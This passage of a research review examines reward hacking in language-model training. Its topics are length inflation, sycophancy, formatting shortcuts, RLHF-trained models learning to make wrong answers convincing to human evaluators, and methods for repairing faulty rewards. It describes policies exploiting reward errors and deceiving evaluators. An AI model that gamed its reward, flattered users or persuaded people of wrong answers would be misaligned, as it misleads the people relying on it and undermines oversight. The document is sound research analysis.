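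They planted most cues by adding text to the front of the review. In one task, the target cue was the word "film" and the irrelevant cue was the article "A", so a prompt with both cues began "A film review:" and a prompt with neither began "Movie review:". The table gives each cue's description length in bits, where fewer bits mean a classifier detects the cue more easily. The last column gives the share of counterexamples the policy needed before it earned a high reward on prompts with only the irrelevant cue.

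| Target cue | Bits | Irrelevant cue | Bits | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash at the start | 159 | Even number of spaces | 897 | None |
| Dollar sign | 107 | Hash sign | 169 | None |
| The word "film" | 174 | The article "A" | 113 | 1% |
| Rating above 6 out of 10 | 207 | The word "review" | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | 907 | Dash at the start | 171 | 50% |

Two tasks use the same pair of cues, the dash and the number of spaces, but swap which one is the target. The policy needed no counterexamples when the target was the dash, but half of the training prompts had to be counterexamples when it was the number of spaces. Since the cues were the same in both tasks, the difference comes from which one was easier to detect.

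The 50% figure overstates how well the policy did. Half of the prompts were counterexamples, a quarter contained both cues, and a quarter contained neither. A policy that always writes in a negative tone is therefore right on 75% of prompts, and GPT-2 learned to do this. It handled the counterexamples by ignoring both cues, which is a case of stalled training. In most tasks with a hard target, the policies also did badly on prompts that contained only the target.

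A very small model trained on strings of digits showed a similar pattern. It had to write a rising sequence if the prompt had a target property and a falling one otherwise. With 10% counterexamples, the model earned over 90% of the reward when the target property was as easy to detect as the irrelevant cue, but it never earned a high reward when the target property was whether the first and last digits matched.

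In the film-review tasks, a learned classifier scored the sentiment of the text, but a fixed rule based on the target cue decided which sentiment to reward. The reward therefore never favoured the irrelevant cue. Cruz and colleagues adapted their design from Lovering and colleagues (2021), who had found the same bias in supervised training, the method used to train reward models.

### How much of the reward is length

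When a language model's answers grow longer during training on a learned reward, the reward model may be overvaluing length. But people may also prefer fuller answers, or earlier training may already have made the language model wordy.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model to each of three comparison datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and trained Llama-7B against each reward model with PPO. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions, so no human chose between them.

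One study sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared answers of similar length from before and after training, to separate the effect of length from other changes. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but within the groups it rose by only 0.02. The rest of the gain came from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
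| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to answers from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap in length, the share was 15%. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so training had less room to lengthen them.

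The table's length reward is a hand-written formula that ignores content. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a target length $L$, it pays

$$1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|.$$

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64 and a 156-token answer gets 1. Models trained on this length-based reward beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the learned rewards did.

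Language models rather than people judged these contests, and they may favour long answers too, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced answers that averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it wrote more descriptive text instead. Without the penalty, the WebGPT answers were longer and won only 53%.

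The length formula shows that an easy signal can reproduce most of the measured benefit of a learned reward, but it doesn't show that the reward model caused the lengthening. To test whether it did, an experimenter has to change the reward model while keeping the starting model and the training method the same.

Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons from the reward model's training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The model trained on the new reward wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, fewer than before training, so the original reward model was responsible for the extra length. The new model also won 57% of contests against the model trained on the original reward.

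The other two datasets gave less clear results. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still got longer. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the new reward model predicted only 52.6% of choices, barely more than chance.

### Why a reward model might start with length

People chose the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, yet length and reward had a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each comparison through the reward model's training. The model gave the two answers nearly equal scores in most comparisons. Most of those it confidently predicted correctly were ones in which people had chosen the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were ones in which they had chosen the shorter answer.

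*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that would explain this. It treats supervised learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both a rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a rule based on length takes 100 bits to describe and predicts 60% of choices, while a rule based on quality takes 2,000 bits and predicts 75%. Recording each choice then takes about 0.97 bits with the length rule and 0.81 bits with the quality rule. The quality rule is 1,900 bits longer but saves about 0.16 bits per comparison, so the length rule gives the shorter total description until there are about 12,000 comparisons.

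The theory predicts that more data can move a network from simple cues to complex ones, but only if the data distinguish between them. Tien and colleagues' result with a simulated runner fits this prediction, since the reward model ranked a bad policy above a good one only when it was trained on few comparisons.

A bias towards simplicity might even correct people's errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to human feedback, which would make this possible. It cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. Such correction seems plausible for scattered errors but less so for a consistent preference for long answers, because length is simpler to detect than quality.

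Policy training may add a similar bias. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes agents that follow a simpler policy for a while before they learn the best one. It suggests that this tendency interacts with simple biases in a reward model, such as a preference for length or lists.

### Later measurements of length

Newer models' answers also grow longer with training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training against a reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of the training that corrected for length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so most of the added text was not needed for the improvement, at least on that benchmark.

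Some of the growth in answer length happens before training on a learned preference reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, reports that answers had already lengthened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers, and during reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes, without a matching gain in usefulness. Comparing a finished chatbot with its pretrained model would therefore overstate how much the reward model lengthens answers.

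The clearest evidence that an error in the reward determines whether answers get longer or shorter comes from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026). The reward came from a critic, a network that estimates how good an answer is, and this critic scored short answers too highly. A policy trained on the critic's raw scores shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy on a validation set fell by 17 points. In further runs, the researchers corrected the bias to four different degrees. Answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%, from the weakest correction to the strongest.

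The policy's answers became longer or shorter depending on which the reward's remaining dependence on length favored. If training simply made models wordier, the answers would have grown in all four runs. The critic's score is a learned reward but not a model of people's choices, so the result does not show which length people prefer.

Testing a reward on its own training data can hide its dependence on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an example from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy's implied reward correlated weakly with length on the original comparisons, but substantially on answers the policy wrote itself.

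### Agreement with the user

People do favour agreement to some extent. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. A reward model that favours agreement may therefore accurately reflect its raters' preferences. It remains unclear how much agreement the language model showed before it was trained on preferences.

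*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from pretrained to released versions. It tested them on multiple-choice questions with a claim such as "I think the answer is B" added to the prompt.

Counting changed answers would have been misleading, because a model keeps its answer if it was confident enough initially. They therefore measured the *gap*, which is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the *push*, which is how much the claim reduces the gap. For example, a pretrained model with a gap of 1 and a push of 1.5 would change its answer, while the released version with a gap of 6 and a push of 4 would keep its answer, although the claim moved it much further.

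Every pretrained model already gave weight to such claims, and gave more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly preserved this order and made the models more confident in their answers. Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of the effect isn't deference.

When the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence.

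This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. In the Tülu-3 family, the fine-tuned model gave in most often, and DPO then reduced the habit. In the OLMo-2 family, giving in became more common at every stage. Training on preferences can evidently strengthen or weaken the habit, which agrees with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models score agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. They also report that one model gave more sycophantic answers after PPO than its fine-tuned version did.

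Comparing training stages shows when a habit appeared, but not which part of a stage caused it. Yao and colleagues also tested mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read only a single letter as the answer, so results may differ for longer answers or for models that reason before answering.

Feedback from an AI judge can also reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that GRPO can make a model agree more when the judge's written criteria describe supportiveness as validation, deference or avoiding conflict. The preference for agreement was already in those criteria, which people wrote or commissioned, so it didn't have to come from raters' choices.

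### Formatting and confidence

A model can add formatting, like length, without knowing more. *BA-DPO* (2026) reviews studies in which lists, markdown and emojis biased training. In one study, even after researchers corrected for length, reward models still favoured the format that the prompt template encouraged, so length doesn't fully explain the preference for formatting.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) groups length, agreeable tone and sycophancy as shortcuts, traits that correlate with people's choices in the training data but aren't what people were choosing.

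Ordinary comparisons make it hard to tell whether a trait is a shortcut or something people value, because a well-formatted answer may also be more careful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses controlled rewrites to separate the trait from the rest of the answer. In the test for vagueness, for example, a language model rewrites an answer to touch on many points without detail, then writes a more specific version of about the same length. If people prefer the specific version and the reward model scores the vague one higher, the reward model overvalues vagueness, and length can't be the reason.

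The evidence on confidence is less direct. Yao and colleagues found that post-training increased the model's lead for its chosen answer by a factor of two to twenty. The released models typically gave their choice a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy. In the Tülu-3 family, confidence grew during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so preference training wasn't the only cause. These probabilities are also for an answer letter, and a model can be certain of a letter but write cautiously, or be unsure of it but write confidently.

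### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

A persuasive tone matters most when people can't easily check an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. They used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

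For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two learned rewards. One came from a model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task, and the other from a model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they wrote a rule by hand. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

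The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced the output.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Learned | Learned | Hand-written |
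| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so an easier set of problems can't explain the rise. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard either.

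To test whether reinforcement learning makes models more persuasive whatever the reward, Wen and colleagues trained further models on an oracle reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the larger increase.

For the questions, however, the oracle reward differed both in being accurate and in ignoring the argument. The models trained on it wrote unconvincing arguments, which often left evaluators unsure. The comparison therefore shows that rewarding persuasive arguments makes errors harder to catch, but not that every inaccuracy in a reward model would do so.

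In the programming task, a wrong program that passed the two tests earned the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward favored neither. Writing a program that passes two simple tests is easier than writing one that passes the full set, which averaged 34 tests. This is good evidence that a model settles for the easier way to earn a reward, but the reward was hand-written rather than learned from human feedback.

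The question-answering results come from learned rewards and are harder to interpret. Approval and correctness rates don't show whether the reward models scored persuasive wrong answers above correct ones, which would mean the optimum had changed, or whether the model failed to find correct answers that scored higher. The description of the training data also lists only the question and answer options as the model's input, not the passage of about 5,000 tokens, although some arguments quote the passage. If the model couldn't read the whole passage, persuasion may have been its only way to increase its reward.

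### The order in which traits spread

Snapshots taken before and after training can't show which trait a policy learned first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tracked traits over 200 steps of training against two reward models, one fitted to psychologists' judgements of replies to patients and the other to people's choices between short stories.

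Both reward scores rose throughout training, while scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The average number of suspect patterns in a counselling reply almost tripled, and over 90% of replies contained at least one.

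A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect when a policy repeatedly opens with "Okay", which a psychologist may not mind in a single reply. On the counselling benchmark, the rating for natural, unformulaic language fell the most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training. Letting the reward model see up to four of the policy's replies in one conversation didn't prevent the decline.

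These traits are easy to produce, but "Okay" was not common at the start. If 1 reply in 200 began with it, its odds must rise about 300-fold to reach 60% under the reweighting formula, so $\lambda b$ has to be about 5.7. A trait that starts at 30% needs a $\lambda b$ of only about 1.3 to reach 60%. The rise of "Okay" therefore suggests a large bonus or strong optimisation more than a high starting frequency. A language model found the patterns by looking for suspicious habits in highly rewarded replies, so the list leaves out traits that the reward model overvalued but the policy never adopted.

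Planting errors in the reward avoids that gap, because the experimenter knows what the reward overvalues. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for one trait at a time to an AI judge's scores, and repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Exploitation began sooner with larger bonuses, but at every bonus size the policy took longer to exploit traits that were less common among good answers.

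Once exploitation had begun, the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the rewarded trait spread. The fixed format, which the untrained model often failed to produce on request, took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, whichever bonus it earned. This is some of the most direct evidence that ease, here the ease of producing a trait, can matter more than the size of the bonus.

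GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain this. If answers to a prompt differ only in whether they earn the bonus, bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 give the same advantages. The size of an error would probably matter more under a method that skips this division, as Baldo and colleagues' version of GRPO does.

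## What changes when the reward or the feedback is repaired

Repairing a reward also tests what was wrong with it. If removing one easy signal restores good behaviour, that signal was the cause. Singhal and colleagues saw this when they balanced the Stack comparisons for length and the answers became shorter and slightly better. If the policy follows another misleading signal instead, the problem is more general than any single error. A repair can also fail because it removes something useful along with the error, and this failure is easy to mistake for either of the other outcomes.

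### When one bias replaces another

The clearest case of replacement comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. An answer of $n$ tokens received

$$r(x,y) - c\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $c$ was 0, 4 or 8. At $c = 8$, cutting 50 tokens was worth 4 points. They ran each setting four times.

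| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models became more confident and less accurate. Their scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the repair a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

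The researchers' explanation is that, once length was penalised, the policy sought reward by sounding confident instead of by writing longer answers. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But training on the unpenalised reward didn't raise confidence, and a policy that drops its hedges to save tokens will sound more confident even if tone has no effect on the reward model's scores. A run trained on the length penalty alone would help separate these explanations.

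Length is also connected to sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. The models' sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs, although a length penalty might be expected to encourage agreement by favoring shorter answers.

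### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the replacement

Developers usually check a repair on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses repairs that measure a bias on such a set and then subtract it. The first step is to approximate the learned reward by a weighted sum of features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy:

$$\tilde r = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \cdots + g_K\phi_K + \text{remainder}.$$

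If $\phi_1$ is length, the repair subtracts $g_1\phi_1$ from the reward. On the audit set, this makes the weight on length exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The subtraction guarantees this result, so checking the weights doesn't show how the repair affects a policy.

The paper's Theorem 3.9 shows that a better way of scoring the same audit set would not solve the problem. The theorem keeps the audit set, the two versions of the reward, the ground-truth reward and the KL penalty fixed, and changes only the starting model. With four different starting models, the same repair has four different outcomes. Every audit score is identical in all four cases because it doesn't depend on the starting model, even if it uses the ground-truth reward of every answer in the set.

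A simplified calculation shows how this can happen, assuming the features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers. Under the reweighting formula, a bonus of $g$ per unit of length changes the average of another feature by $\lambda g$ times that feature's covariance with length, and removing the bonus reverses the change. The table uses $\lambda g = 2$.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
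|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | Overcorrection |

The GRPO runs resemble the third row. In this calculation, the next trait to spread is whichever one tends to occur in short answers from the starting model. The trait doesn't have to be common or earn a higher score from the reward model.

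A second theorem shows what evidence would be enough to rule out substitution, though only among the features developers measure. They have to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired one, then compare the ground-truth reward and every other suspect feature in the two policies' answers. None of the 30 published repairs the researchers reviewed reported all of this evidence. Twelve reported an improvement in the policy's answers but did not track the other features.

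They also retested a length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers to a set of chat prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the new bias can affect which answer it picks. With one corrected reward model, best-of-N accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

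### Changing the comparisons

Developers can instead train the reward model on evidence that a trait doesn't matter. If two answers are equally good but differ in length, a reward model should score them equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) added such ties to ordinary comparisons and picked each tie's winner at random.

Ties break the connection between quality and a trait such as length, because the two answers differ in the trait but are equally good. Adding more ordinary comparisons would not have the same effect. If longer answers win more often, or tend to be better, those patterns remain however large the dataset grows.

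Some ties affect training more than others. If the model scores one of the tied answers higher by $m$, training pushes the two scores together with a strength proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. This push is almost eight times as strong at $m = 2$ as at $m = 0.2$, and it vanishes when the scores are equal. Moya and colleagues therefore selected the ties with the largest score differences.

They tested this by training a small Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in training but negatively in the test. With 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the number of emojis was the misleading cue, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

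Moya and colleagues trained the policy with DPO, so they did not test reinforcement learning against a reward model. In the hotel task, each tie replaced all seven misleading fields at once, so the model gained nothing by shifting its reliance from one to another. They could do this because they had built the cues themselves. With real answers, someone has to identify the misleading traits and change them without affecting quality.

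### Changing the reward model

Ye and colleagues built a reward model, PRISM, that is supposed to be insensitive to a list of named traits. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, they minimise

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - aK\big) + b\sum_j \rho_j^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the two answers have similar traits. Such pairs need a slightly larger difference in reward, so comparisons that the traits can't explain get more weight. The second term penalises the correlation $\rho_j$ between the reward and each trait within a batch of training examples.

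PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, against 87.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On another benchmark, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. By the theorem above, we cannot tell from that result whether a policy would find something else to exploit. Ye and colleagues also compared policies, using DPO and the best of eight sampled answers, and PRISM gave higher win rates than the other reward models without unusually long answers. But choosing the best of eight answers keeps a policy close to where it started, at a KL divergence of at most about 1.2, and they did not train a policy with reinforcement learning against PRISM.

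The list of traits also included an AI judge's rating of helpfulness, which is hard to regard as a shortcut. Removing every correlation with helpfulness would make a reward model worse. The penalty was evidently too weak to do this, but including helpfulness illustrates the risk of overcorrection.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid naming the traits. Their model, CausalRM, splits its internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while CausalRM's training alters that part until the prediction fails. Another term in the training objective keeps enough detail in the two parts combined to reconstruct the original description.

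A policy trained with PPO against CausalRM averaged 74.0% on two mathematics tests, compared with 67.8% for one trained against an ordinary reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. A policy trained with a related method, which filters the description without dividing it, averaged 48.0%, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

For length and sycophancy, Yang and colleagues tested only the reward model. In the sycophancy test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When the phrase no longer indicated the better answer, CausalRM lost an average of 1.7 points of accuracy, while an ordinary reward model lost 11.4. Recognising this simple phrase is different from recognising agreement with a false belief.

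It isn't obvious why the division should separate real quality from shortcuts. If length predicts people's choices, the second network's success pushes length out of the part that the reward ignores. Only the limit on how much information the part it uses can hold discourages the reward from relying on length. The policies improved, but that doesn't establish that the reward now depends on what caused people's choices.

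A simpler approach is to fit several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and use their average or lowest score. If four models make independent errors of about 1 point, their average is off by about half a point. But if all four have learned to favor longer answers, their average will favor them too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Since every model is likely to learn a simple cue, ensembles should be less effective against easily detected signals than against errors unique to one model.

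### Repairing a hand-written reward with comparisons

Comparisons can also repair a reward that someone has written by hand. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the original formula and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The researchers train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. They fit the correction to these comparisons, train again and repeat.

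If a comparison contradicts the hand-written reward, the correction could raise the better attempt's score or lower the worse one's. The method favours the second, on the assumption that most faulty rewards score something too highly. If the hand-written reward already ranks the two attempts correctly, the method discourages any correction.

The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks whose proxy rewards had known flaws. In one, the proxy rewarded average traffic speed, and self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so that vehicles already on the motorway could go faster. In another, a sprinkler made tomatoes look watered when they weren't. The other two involved pandemic lockdowns and insulin doses. The researchers trained policies with PPO and repeated each condition three times.

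After two rounds of correction, PBRR outperformed every alternative in three tasks. In the traffic task, it matched a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons and uses an ensemble to choose which comparisons to request. That method was less stable, because small changes in the learned reward sometimes caused large changes in the policy. These tasks therefore needed only a limited correction to the hand-written reward, most of which was worth keeping.

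However, the correction created a new misleading signal when the researchers dropped the two restrictions and only fitted the comparisons. The corrected reward then overvalued bad actions that the reference policy took. That policy had won many comparisons, so its mistakes often appeared alongside success, much like fast rotation in Tien and colleagues' robot arm.

In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training on the repaired reward did not hurt performance. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell, so the repaired reward still contained an error that a policy could exploit. A program with access to the ground-truth reward made all the comparisons, so the results show what a correction can do with suitable labels but do not test the effect of human labeling errors.

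### Vetting each experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, left the faulty reward in place and controlled which experiences the agent learned from. The agent first trains on data that contain no exploits, and uses them to learn a reward model and estimates of long-term value. After that, whenever it receives a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, it carries out a check:

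1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, but only one of them on the new experience.
2. It scores the two resulting policies with its current reward model and value estimates.
3. It discards the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

In one task, the agent should push a box up, but a button at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent presses it. A copy of the agent that learns from these points keeps pressing the button and moves the box down. The agent's reward model has never been exposed to these points, so it gives that copy a low score, and the agent discards the experience.

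If the scores are always within $\epsilon$ of the ground truth, the agent never accepts an experience that would make its policy more than $2\epsilon$ worse, and never rejects one that would make it more than $2\epsilon$ better. In four grid worlds and three simulated robotics tasks, agents with this check performed about as well as agents trained on the ground-truth reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robotics tasks.

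Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents without the check to find out how much it contributed. These agents learned from every experience but got their rewards from a reward model frozen after training on the clean data. They matched the agents trained on the ground truth in five of the seven tasks. In those five, replacing the faulty reward was enough to restore good behaviour, which is strong evidence that the extra rewards had caused the failures.

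The frozen reward model failed in a task where agents should avoid a punishment cell whether or not a supervisor is present. Nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the ground truth. The clean data always included a supervisor, and the model did not generalize to episodes without one. Its other failure was in a tomato-watering task, where the comparison isn't fair because the agents with the check also had a model of the world that distinguished watered tomatoes from ones that only looked watered.

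In one run with a four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the learned reward model until the predicted return was far above anything achievable, and its real performance collapsed. Replacing the hand-written reward with a learned one had removed the original misleading signal but introduced a new one. Ibarz and colleagues had found the same kind of exploitation with frozen reward models in Atari games.

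The check works only on unexpected rewards. Opryshko and colleagues point out that it would not stop the circling boat if the reward model had already learned to reward hitting targets. In the robotics tasks, they could use random behaviour as clean data because it was unlikely to trigger the faulty bonus. A signal that the starting policy already earns often would appear in such data, and the agent would learn to treat it as legitimate, so the method offers little protection against easy rewards of this kind.

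### Whether one repair serves both kinds of reward

Correcting a reward in response to the policy's latest behaviour works for both hand-written and learned rewards. PBRR did this for hand-written rewards, and in the Atari games, new comparisons stopped agents from continuing to exploit a learned reward. In both cases, the labeller must be able to recognise the exploit as bad. Rewarding an easy objective only when an answer also meets a hard one should also work with either kind of reward, if developers can check the hard objective.

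Keeping the policy close to a trusted one has similar limits in both settings. For language models, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. Opryshko and colleagues asked whether any penalty strength would rank the right policy above both a safe starting policy and an exploiting one. In a grid world where a switch made worthless rocks score 10 points, no strength did this in any of ten runs, with either of two distance measures. The right policy was too far from the starting one, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit also prevented improvement on the starting policy.

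Other repairs depend on where the reward came from. A designer can rewrite a shaping reward in potential-based form and know, without collecting data, that the agent no longer gains extra reward by going in circles. No such formula exists for a reward model that has learned to favour confident answers. Developers must first suspect that confidence is the problem, then correct the model with examples of confident answers that are poor and hesitant answers that are good.

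The repairs that work for both hand-written and learned rewards suggest a common cause in policy training, which exploits errors that make either kind of reward too high. They are weaker evidence on whether ease determines which error the policy exploits. None of these experiments varied ease while holding the size of the error fixed, and in the length-penalty runs, confidence may have risen only because confident answers are shorter. A more direct test would plant several errors of known size in a reward, remove the one the policy exploits, and record whether the policy then exploits the largest remaining error or the easiest.
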